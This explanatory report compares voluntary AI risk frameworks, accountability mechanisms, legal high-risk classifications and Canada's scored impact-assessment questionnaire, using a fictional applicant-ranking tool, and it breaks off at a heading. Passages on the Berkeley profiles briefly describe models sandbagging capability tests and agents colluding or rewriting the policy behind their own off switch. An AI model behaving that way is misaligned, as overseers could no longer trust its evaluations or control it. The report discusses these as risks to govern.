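# Accountability, impact assessment and red teaming as additions to voluntary AI risk management frameworks

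## What voluntary frameworks ask for and what they leave out

An AI risk management framework is a published set of practices for finding, measuring and treating the harms that an organisation's AI systems might cause. The main American example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023 after Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary resource for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST does not certify organisations that follow it.

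Most AI governance takes the form of voluntary guidance. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a comparison of the leading frameworks, notes that an OECD observatory tracks well over a thousand AI policy initiatives and that the overwhelming majority are not binding. Legislators, regulators and researchers have therefore added or proposed mechanisms to give the guidance some force, especially for high-risk systems, which can seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. One is the impact assessment, a documented study, normally made before deployment, of whom a system affects, how, and what its owner will do about it. Another is red teaming, structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. Others include incident reports, independent audits, binding rules for agencies and banks, and laws that reward companies for following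 a framework. Judging what any of these adds requires knowing what the voluntary frameworks already contain.

### How the AI RMF works

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening part of the framework, defines risk as a composite of two things: how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. NIST also runs a Playbook, an online companion that lists suggested actions, and its chapter on governance, NIST's *Govern*, gives the usual way of combining the two:

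risk ≈ impact × likelihood

The organisation then places the score on a scale, which may be as simple as red, amber and green. Suppose a lender scores the severity of harms from 1 to 100. If it multiplies likelihood by severity, a model with a 20% yearly chance of causing a harm of 5 gets the same risk score, 1, as a model with a 1% chance of causing a harm of 100. NIST also allows a "qualitative combination" of likelihood and severity, which lets the lender give more weight to the rare, severe harm.

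NIST acknowledges that the information used to manage AI risk can be poor. Experts do not agree on robust ways to measure the risk, laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use, and people can oversimplify or game a metric. A system's developer may not tell the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, how the risks were measured. A risk that nobody can measure may be high or low.

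NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts AI risk management into four functions. It divides each function into categories, and each category into subcategories that describe outcomes an organisation should reach.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Sets policies, roles, training and oversight for all its AI work |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Establishes a system's purpose, setting and likely impacts |
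| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests the system and tracks the risks found in mapping |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decides how to treat the risks, then monitors and responds to incidents |

Govern runs through the other three functions. Mapping should give an organisation enough knowledge to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. But NIST stresses that the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order, and it lets organisations choose which categories to use. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say that they use the AI RMF, even if they had few practices in common.

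The Govern function shows how the framework moves from broad functions to specific actions. Its category Govern 2 calls for "accountability structures", so that the right people have the power, training and responsibility to deal with AI risks. Subcategory Govern 2.1 narrows this to "roles and responsibilities and lines of communication", which the organisation should document and make clear to its staff. In the Playbook, NIST suggests concrete steps, such as a policy of putting system development and system testing under separate management. The reasoning is that testers who report to a risk office or directly to executives are less prone to groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy, and harder for a product team to bypass. The Playbook also lists questions to answer in the documentation, such as who is ultimately responsible for the AI's decisions and whether that person knows its limitations.

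Separating testers from developers is probably the most useful item in this chain, but it appears only at the bottom, as a suggestion. A company could therefore satisfy Govern 2.1 with a clear organisation chart even if its head of product also ran the tests.

Other subcategories concern people other than staff. Under Govern 4.2, teams document the risks and potential impacts of their technology and "communicate about the impacts more broadly". Under Map 5.1, they record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. Govern 5.1 calls for policies to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate feedback from those external to the team". Measure 3.3 provides for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. The voluntary text thus already contains the basic elements of impact assessment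 and appeal. NIST has also issued profiles, which are versions of the framework for one technology or sector, including one for generative AI in 2024.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the standing policies, responsibilities and reviews through which it runs its AI work. According to Dhiman, the requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10 and follow the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting as the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation that adopts the standard must assess its AI risks, as well as the impacts of any system that could strongly affect individuals, groups or society. Adoption is voluntary, but an accredited body can certify the management system, which is not possible with the AI RMF. The standard covers the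 organisation's processes rather than the merits of any one product, and it leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

### What is missing

NIST states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe" risk tolerance, meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Where no law or sector rule sets a limit, the organisation should define a reasonable one. It may then mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, and the *Manage* chapter of NIST's Playbook suggests that it document the choice. A company can therefore accept a risk of harm to other people, document the decision, and remain within the framework.

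NIST is firmer about systems that present unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring. It writes that work on such a system and use of it "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has the risks under control. However, the company that profits from the system also decides whether the risk is unacceptable.

Organisations also have no duty to publish their documentation. One that carried out all 72 subcategories would produce many documents but could keep most of them private. NIST does want organisations to document, for buyers and end users, any risks that remain untreated. The Playbook also suggests having a policy on public disclosure of impact assessments, audits and test results, but such a policy could allow an organisation to disclose very little. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for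 AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST released draft templates for public-facing AI documentation in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September. NIST plans to pass the finished draft to a standards organisation. The templates would make published documents easier to compare, but companies could still choose not to publish.

Outside review is optional under the NIST framework, although NIST itself observes that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a colleague from another department is enough.

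An organisation that ignores the framework, or adopts it and then neglects it, faces no penalty from NIST and has no certificate to lose.

### A four-part test of accountability

Whether these omissions matter depends on what accountability means. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability in applications built on large language models, describes it as one of the most invoked and least precisely used ideas in AI governance. The most useful definition comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgment is negative.

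A forum in this sense is whoever is entitled to the explanation, which could be a person, an organisation or even the general public. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) breaks Bovens's account into steps. The actor informs the forum about its performance, results or procedures. The forum can then question the actor and challenge the information or the conduct, after which it may pass judgement, and consequences may follow. For example, a city housing office that uses software to rank applicants is accountable to an ombudsman if it must hand over its error rates, answer the ombudsman's questions and reopen cases when the ombudsman finds fault. Just posting a statement of principles on its website would not make the office accountable to anyone, even if they were sincere.

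Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, which is the relationship just described, from accountability as a virtue, a quality one may praise in an official or an organisation. Much confusion in AI governance comes from switching between these two meanings. NIST, for instance, lists "accountable and transparent" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, but an organisation can cultivate such a characteristic without answering to anyone.

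Bovens's definition yields four questions about any mechanism: who must account, to whom, on what evidence, and with what consequence? *LAAF* lists five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and holds that an accountability relation exists only when all five are present. The four-part version puts standards and process under evidence, because a forum can learn little from an error rate of 3% until it knows what rate is acceptable and can ask how the company obtained the figure. Timing also belongs under evidence. *Designing Accountable Systems* interprets Bovens as expecting the actor to keep the forum regularly informed, whereas a rival definition by Lindberg lets the forum demand an account whenever it likes. A yearly public report fits Bovens's model, and a regulator's power to call for documents fits Lindberg's.

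Bovens's definition leaves open who should belong to the forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues on moral grounds that it should include people who have been harmed, or their representatives. A company that answers fully to its largest customer may meet Bovens's definition without answering at all to the people its system has turned down for a job.

The AI RMF does well at establishing who must account for AI risk. Under Govern 2.1 the organisation assigns roles, and under Govern 2.3 its executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Those who must account do so mostly to the same leadership. Outsiders may give feedback, and under Measure 3.3 they may appeal, but the organisation designs the appeal process and hears the appeals. There is plenty of evidence, but outsiders have no right to see it or ask for more. The consequences are also internal.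 Under Manage 1.1 management decides whether a project should proceed, and under Manage 2.4 the organisation keeps the means to switch off a system that does not work as intended.

So a company that follows the AI RMF conscientiously can make its engineers accountable to its executives in Bovens's full sense. This is useful because many failures begin with a warning that nobody was responsible for acting on. But the framework does not require the company to account to anyone outside it.

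### The argument over staying voluntary

Defenders of voluntary guidance point out that the same text has to serve a hospital, a small software firm and a developer of the most capable models. NIST holds that acceptable risk depends heavily on the use and the setting, and adds that small and medium-sized organisations may face different difficulties from large ones. The poor state of measurement also supports the defenders' case, because a legislator who set a numerical limit today would have to base it on a metric that experts still dispute. The White House made the political case in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, calling AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

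Uptake also counts in the AI RMF's favour. Dhiman describes the framework as widely adopted and reports that it is increasingly an expected baseline for US agencies and in procurement. Some states have also written it into law. The number of adopters would be a weak measure, because an organisation can call itself a user whether it carries out five subcategories or all 72. Procurement matters more here, because a government buyer can demand documents and refuse the contract. The buyer then acts as an accountability forum that can impose consequences, and the framework is no longer entirely voluntary for the seller.

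Voluntary frameworks may also encourage candour, since a company that expects a regulator or a plaintiff to read its risk register has a reason to write less in it. Voluntary arrangements can secure access that a legal demand might not, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation offers some evidence. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) lists what the center gains from memoranda of understanding with partners that include frontier laboratories: privileged access to models before and after deployment, confidential sharing of evaluation results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards. This is deeper access than most auditors could hope for, but it depends on the laboratories' continued consent, and the confidentiality that makes them willing also keeps the results from the public.

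NIST itself writes that risk management works only if organisations maintain suitable accountability mechanisms, roles, culture and incentives, and it concedes that its framework alone will neither bring these about nor "provide the appropriate incentives". NIST's account of residual risk, the risk left after treatment, shows the problem with incentives. The organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, but the residual risk falls directly on end users and affected communities. Careless organisations are also likely to be the last to adopt a voluntary framework, so it would mostly help those that were already careful.

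Much of the dispute depends on why organisations mishandle AI risk. Free, adaptable guidance is close to the ideal remedy for those that lack knowledge, and a penalty would mainly frighten them. But more guidance changes nothing when organisations know the risk and find it cheaper to let others bear it. Both situations surely exist, and the second is more likely with high-risk systems, where the person harmed is often an applicant, a patient or a suspect rather than a paying customer. The flexibility argument against legislation is also narrower than its defenders tend to suppose. It is a reasonable objection to a law that dictates one testing method for every system, but a much weaker one to a law that lets the company choose the method and requires it to explain the results to somebody.

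Even the AI Action Plan lists "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the reasons why sectors such as health care are slow to adopt AI. If that is right, some clarity about duties would speed adoption, which is the plan's own aim.

### The revision of the AI RMF

That plan also prompted the first full revision of the framework. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The item appears under "Recommended Policy Actions" in AGORA's copy, so it was not an executive order, although NIST describes itself on its website as "tasked" with the change.

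Taken literally, the recommendation would change little of the framework's core. None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation or climate change by name; the closest is Measure 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability. Diversity appears most prominently in Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and also in Map 1.2, on the make-up of the teams that study a system's context. Cutting these passages would weaken the advice on who should take part when a company considers its risks. The subcategories on roles, documenting impacts and outside feedback mention none of the three subjects.

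Revising the AI RMF took NIST well over a year, and in March 2026 it still listed the revision as a future task. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" and asked for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal documents from autumn 2026 use in place of "AI". NIST calls the draft the successor to the AI RMF 1.0, and the announcement's illustration still lists Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

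## How an organisation applies a framework to its high-risk systems

An organisation that adopts the AI RMF has to turn 72 general outcomes into work on particular systems. It usually lists its AI systems, sorts them by risk, chooses or writes a profile, assigns owners and controls, collects evidence, and then decides whether to deploy. Dhiman describes much the same work as a four-step cycle that starts with an inventory and repeats as laws and systems change.

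In this fictional example, a regional authority wants to buy a tool for ranking job applicants. It receives 20,000 applications a year for 1,000 posts. The tool uses a language model to read each applicant's CV and written answers, and gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters can override the ranking, but they normally read only the top quarter (5,000 applications) and leave the other 15,000 unread.

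### Listing the systems

The organisation first makes an inventory of its AI systems, as the AI RMF calls for under Govern 1.6. A useful entry records what the system does, who supplies it, who is responsible for it inside the organisation, what data it uses and whom it affects. Later steps will miss any system that isn't listed. A system can go unlisted when a department buys a tool on a budget too small for central purchasing to notice, or when a vendor adds an AI feature to software the organisation already uses. The authority could acquire applicant ranking through an update to its recruitment software, without anybody deciding to buy it.

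Another cause, according to Dhiman, is that security, risk and legal teams often run separate programmes, each with its own inventory and risk register. A tool can then be on the security team's list as a cloud service but missing from the legal team's list of systems that affect people's rights.

Inventory entries also go out of date. As *LAAF* points out, providers change a model's weights, safety layers and standing instructions after release, and deployers change the prompts and documents they feed into it. The system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Unless the inventory records a version number and a date, nobody can tell which version of the system a test result describes.

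### Sorting them by risk

The organisation next puts each system in a risk tier and records why. It can base the tier on its own risk score. Suppose the authority estimates a 5% yearly chance that the tool will develop a serious fault, such as marking down people with career breaks, and rates the severity at 30 out of 100. The score is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and on the authority's scale anything below 2 is green.

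The law may still treat the same tool as high-risk. Dhiman recommends recording both results, so that a favourable internal score never replaces a legal classification. That is sensible here because the score is the product of two guesses by the authority.

Legal definitions of high-risk AI vary widely. Annex III of the EU AI Act, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in its July 2026 wording, lists particular uses in eight areas. US federal agencies have used broader descriptions. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes a White House memorandum, M-24-10, that covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems. Its replacement, M-25-21 of April 2025, merged the two into "high-impact" AI. Colorado's new statute, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines its scope by the decision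 being made. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the statute covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone.

| | EU AI Act, Annex III | US federal "high-impact" AI | Colorado "consequential decisions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose systems | Those of public and private bodies | Those that federal agencies use | Those of companies of any size and nonprofits |
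| Areas | Biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | Civil rights and privacy; access to services, credit, housing and jobs; health and safety; critical infrastructure; strategic assets | Finance, housing, education, employment, health care, insurance, essential public services |
| Influence on the decision | A listed use counts unless it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome | The output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
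| Private employer's tool that ranks applicants | Inside | Outside, because the employer is not an agency | Inside |
| Private landlord's tool that ranks tenants by references | Outside, because the annex does not list housing | Outside, because the landlord is not an agency | Inside |
| Safety component in a city's water supply | Inside | Outside, because a city is not a federal agency | Outside, because it makes no decision about a person |

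The landlord's tool would probably fall into the EU's high-risk category if it also scored tenants' creditworthiness, which Annex III lists. Colorado and the EU also differ on car insurance, because Colorado covers insurance in general, while the pricing entry in Annex III covers only life and health insurance.

Small differences in wording can matter as much as the list of areas. California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a human counts as involved only if they understand the output, review it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A large private employer in California might argue that its recruiters meet this test. They plausibly do for the applications they read, but if they worked like the authority's recruiters, they would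 never look at three-quarters of the applications.

### When the provider classifies itself

Under the EU AI Act, the provider makes the initial judgement about whether a listed use is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

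Providers have an interest in reading these conditions in their own favour. The Act therefore requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasoning before it sells the system, to register the system, and to give the documentation to a national authority on request. An AI RMF user that places its own tool in a low tier doesn't have to explain that choice to anyone. Under the Act, however, the authority sees the documentation only if it asks, and it can ask only about systems it knows of.

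The European Commission gives examples of which recruitment tools are high-risk. It exempts software that sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database and tools that schedule interviews. A tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Background-check software is also high-risk if its output largely determines who advances, even when human review is formally part of the process.

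The regional authority's tool is therefore high-risk under EU law, regardless of how the vendor describes it. A vendor could start with an exempt CV database and add ranking in a later release, so the classification needs review whenever the product changes.

The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the Commission's guidelines on these questions, but the draft appeared only on 19 May, with consultation open until 23 June, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports. For each purpose in Annex III, the draft gives examples of uses that are high-risk, uses that are not, and uses that fall under the exemption, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who studied the legislative history of Article 6, finds that the final text includes safeguards but that several problems remain. Yusifli's larger objection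 is that the Act treats workplace AI as a matter of product safety and so fails to address the employer's power over the worker, a problem that correct classification would not solve.

### Choosing or writing a profile

Once an organisation knows which systems matter most, it decides which of the framework's outcomes to pursue for them and records these in a document called a profile. It may write its own profile or start from a published one, such as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024).

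The Generative AI Profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- poor arrangements between humans and AI, such as over-reliance
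- damage to the integrity of information
- weaker information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- problems with third-party components and suppliers

NIST attaches more than two hundred suggested actions to these risks and sorts them by the AI RMF's functions. No organisation needs all of them for one system. The authority would concentrate on bias, privacy, over-reliance, suppliers and confabulation, such as a language model inventing a gap in someone's employment history. It should also consider what NIST calls an algorithmic monoculture, which one employer's risk register would not normally show. If many employers use the same model, they can all make the same mistake about the same person, leaving them with nowhere else to apply.

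A user in late 2026 has to allow for the profile's limits. NIST's working group considered only governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST also confined the profile to risks with an evidence base in July 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Companies now give AI agents long tasks with little supervision, so some of the risks NIST left out now arise in ordinary business. NIST is extending the series to other settings, and *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile for AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems.

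A group at the University of California, Berkeley addressed severe risks earlier. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risks, so they drafted some for it. They adapted a scale from NIST's security guidance so that an assessor could rate harm to society as a whole, and recommended a separate profile for general-purpose models. The group published version 1.0 of that profile in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025.

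*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for developers of the largest models. Unlike NIST, it sets minimum expectations. A developer that uses the profile should set thresholds for unacceptable risk, identify foreseeable misuse, use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, and track important risks that nobody can yet measure. Version 1.1 added material on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability when tested for hazardous capabilities. Sandbagging affects the whole sequence because a developer that trusts such a test would put the model in too low a tier.

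In February 2026 the Berkeley center published another profile, for AI agents, which PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) attributes to Nada Madkour and colleagues. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that the profile identifies real risks, including collusion between agents and subversion of oversight, but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address." The objection is strong for any control that an agent could alter. An organisation cannot count an off switch as an independent safeguard if the agent can rewrite the policy that governs the switch.

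All these profiles are voluntary, but in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* (Tech Policy Press), members of the Berkeley group call for mandatory standards for developers of general-purpose models, and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them.

### Owners, controls and evidence

Someone has to produce the outcomes that a profile describes, so the organisation keeps a register that links each risk to a control (a specific measure against that risk) and names the person responsible for it. For the ranking tool, one entry might read: "Each month, recruiters read 100 randomly chosen applications from below the cut-off; owner, head of recruitment."

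Organisations have had less help with this step for AI than for cybersecurity. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) noted in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that NIST's cybersecurity catalogue lists about 1,000 detailed controls in 20 families, and that AI then had no equivalent. The 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, published two months later, filled part of the gap. An organisation seeking certification uses a Statement of Applicability to record which of them it applies. The owner of a particular system still has to invent many of its controls.

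Responsibility is harder to assign when a vendor built the system. In their 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues propose assigning each risk task to whoever in the supply chain has, or can develop, the information or capability to do it. Neither the vendor nor the authority can test the ranking tool properly alone, because the vendor knows what data went into training and can alter the scoring, while the authority knows whom it hired and can find out how they performed.

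The arrangement fails when the vendor keeps its share of the information private. NIST lists opaque third-party components among its twelve risks and notes that poor visibility into training data makes risks harder to estimate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents AI agents and their developers, found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and societal impacts. A buyer has most leverage before it signs, so the authority could require, as conditions of the contract, test results by applicant group, notice of model changes and access for its own testers. If the vendor refuses, the authority should record the refusal as an open risk and weigh it when deciding whether to buy.

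The evidence consists of risk and impact assessments, test reports, logs and incident records. Dhiman suggests deciding in advance which artefacts to keep, so that the same set can serve internal managers, a certification auditor and a regulator. Barrett and colleagues add that developers should document the options they considered and the reasons for their choices. Test results alone would not let an outsider judge whether management had ignored a better option. Barrett and colleagues want much of this documentation made public, though a developer may withhold details such as security vulnerabilities and show them to auditors instead.

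### Deciding whether to deploy

The organisation should record its decision to proceed, which falls under Manage 1.1, in a signed document that states the reasons and conditions. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking all their minimum steps at each such "go/no-go" decision, including decisions about major investments. An organisation that first asks whether to proceed after it has paid for the system and retrained its staff will find it hard to say no.

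A threshold that management sets before it sees the results also helps. Suppose the authority decides that people with career breaks must reach the top quarter at no less than 80% of the rate for other applicants. It then runs the tool on last year's 20,000 applications:

| Fictional trial | Applicants | In the top quarter | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 17,500 | 4,550 | 26% |
| Career break | 2,500 | 450 | 18% |

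The ratio is 18 ÷ 26, or about 69%, so the tool misses the threshold. The authority can reject the tool, have the vendor fix it, or deploy it anyway. The AI RMF permits all three, but because of the threshold, anyone who chooses to deploy must explain in writing why a limit that seemed right beforehand no longer applies. The trial also shows that the earlier estimate of a 5% chance of this fault was far too low.

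### What crosswalks can and cannot do

Many organisations have to satisfy more than one framework. A crosswalk is a table that matches each requirement in one framework with its nearest counterpart in another, and it is meant to prevent duplicate work. NIST has published crosswalks between the AI RMF and international standards, and the Berkeley group maps its profile to the EU AI Act, among other rules.

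Dhiman's crosswalk groups the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act under eight subjects, such as data governance and human oversight. The authority's career-break test would fall under data governance, where it could serve as evidence for the AI RMF's Map and Measure functions, ISO/IEC 42001's data controls and Article 10 of the Act. Risk assessment, documentation, oversight and monitoring overlap similarly. This saves work because one well-designed test can go into three files.

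But matching rows do not make the frameworks interchangeable. The Act imposes requirements on each high-risk system, so the authority's vendor could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system and still sell a ranking tool that fails Article 10. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance. Under the Act, following a harmonised European standard will create a presumption of conformity once the EU has adopted such standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not do so by itself.

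Risk levels under the Act and the AI RMF do not correspond either, because the Act assigns them mostly from a list of intended purposes, while an AI RMF user estimates them in context. This is why the ranking tool is green on the authority's scale but high-risk under EU law. A crosswalk that merged the two results into a single "medium" would misstate both.

### Evidence from use

It is much easier to establish whether organisations produce this paperwork than whether it reduces harm. *LAAF* reviewed 122 studies from January 2022 to March 2026 and found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects. The technical studies measured errors and bias, but the governance studies did not measure oversight or redress. The review covers applications of language models, so it does not directly test the AI RMF. Irigoyen and colleagues similarly find that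 risk-assessment methods in general are often theoretical or confined to one domain, without broad validation across different kinds of organisation.

Published applications are mostly demonstrations. Dhiman works through two hypothetical examples, a clinical system and a credit-scoring system, and acknowledges that no long-term field study or controlled experiment has validated the scheme. The Berkeley group has gone further by testing its guidance retrospectively on existing foundation models. Such a test can reveal unclear instructions and missing information, but it cannot show that following the guidance at the time would have changed a developer's decision.

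To test whether a framework reduces harm, a study could follow the same organisations before and after they adopt it, ideally with different adoption dates. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would not be enough, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt a framework. The study should count harms instead of documents. For the ranking tool, it would count well-qualified applicants whom the tool placed too low for anyone to read. Recruiters could estimate that number by reading a random sample of the 15,000 applications they now skip.

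## Impact assessment by scored questionnaire

An impact assessment examines a system's possible harms before it goes into use, when the owner can still change or cancel the system and before it has harmed anyone. In *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2018), Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer, described impact assessment as a way to analyse the possible consequences of an initiative and recommend how to deploy it. He was proposing such a tool for Canadian departments, for political as well as technical reasons. In an Ipsos poll that May, only 28% of Canadians found it acceptable for government to use AI to carry out policies such as deciding who can immigrate.

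Canada adopted impact assessment in 2019 as a questionnaire with a numerical score and made it compulsory for federal departments. The score determines which safeguards a department must put in place.

### Older forms of impact assessment

The model for impact assessment comes from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement, including alternatives, before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that these duties are procedural, so an agency that has properly described the damage a project will do may still go ahead with it.

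Privacy impact assessments followed in the 1990s, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation now requires one for any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. A company that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the privacy regulator before it starts processing. The regulator reviews the assessment and can object, a role the environmental statute leaves largely to the courts.

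Both forms depend on timing. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of earlier research, found several studies in which officials carried out assessments after making the key policy decisions. Some health impact assessments never reached the decision-makers because the assessors did not finish in time.

### How Canada's questionnaire works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets Canada's rules for systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, such as whether to grant a benefit. The Secretariat is the department of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. Before a system goes into use, a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

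The directive applies even when an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes partial automation, such as a score that an officer sees before deciding. The directive also covers hiring for the public service. The Secretariat itself published an assessment for a pilot of Knockri, a staffing tool, on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

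The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer carries a number of points.

| Area | Subject | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is responsible for it | 9 | 17 |
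| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment; how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, when, and what it did with the feedback | 4 | 10 |
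| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up the two totals separately and then works out a "current score":

- if the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, current score = raw impact score
- if the mitigation score is 80% or more, current score = raw impact score × 0.85

Dividing the current score by 169 gives a percentage, which puts the system in one of four levels. Level I (little or no impact) covers percentages up to 25%, level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, level III (high) 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) 76% and above.

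Under these weights, questions about data can add more points than questions about effects on people, which a reader might not expect. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact, and zero everywhere else, would have 60 points out of 169, or about 36%, which would put it in level II. A real system with such grave effects would surely score points in other areas too, but it would need those points to reach level III.

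The Secretariat tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on the risk questions, a department that has never studied how its system affects disabled people can end up with a lower risk score than one that studied the matter and found a problem. Choosing the highest score for an unknown risk would give departments a reason to investigate it.

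Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when it is meant to shape the design, and again shortly before the system goes into use, to check that the answers still describe what they built. They publish the second version. They must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. In principle, this addresses the late timing that the Scottish review found.

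### What each level requires

The directive attaches duties to the levels. These are the main ones in the text that applied from April 2023:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation | Notice, plus published documentation |
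| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation with every refusal | Individual explanation with every refusal | Individual explanation with every refusal |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
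| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Canadian departments use Gender-based Analysis Plus to study how a policy affects people of different sexes, ages, ethnic origins and abilities. The deputy head is the department's most senior official. For peer review, the department may consult academics, specialists at other public bodies, researchers from non-governmental organisations or a contractor. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary. Review by a contractor is a weaker check than it appears, because the department chooses and pays the reviewer.

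Some duties apply at every level. Departments must consult their lawyers, test for bias, monitor outcomes and tell clients how to challenge a decision. If a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outside parties audit it.

No score rules a system out. A level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval, but the Board can approve any system the law permits.

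### What the 80% threshold does to the ranking tool

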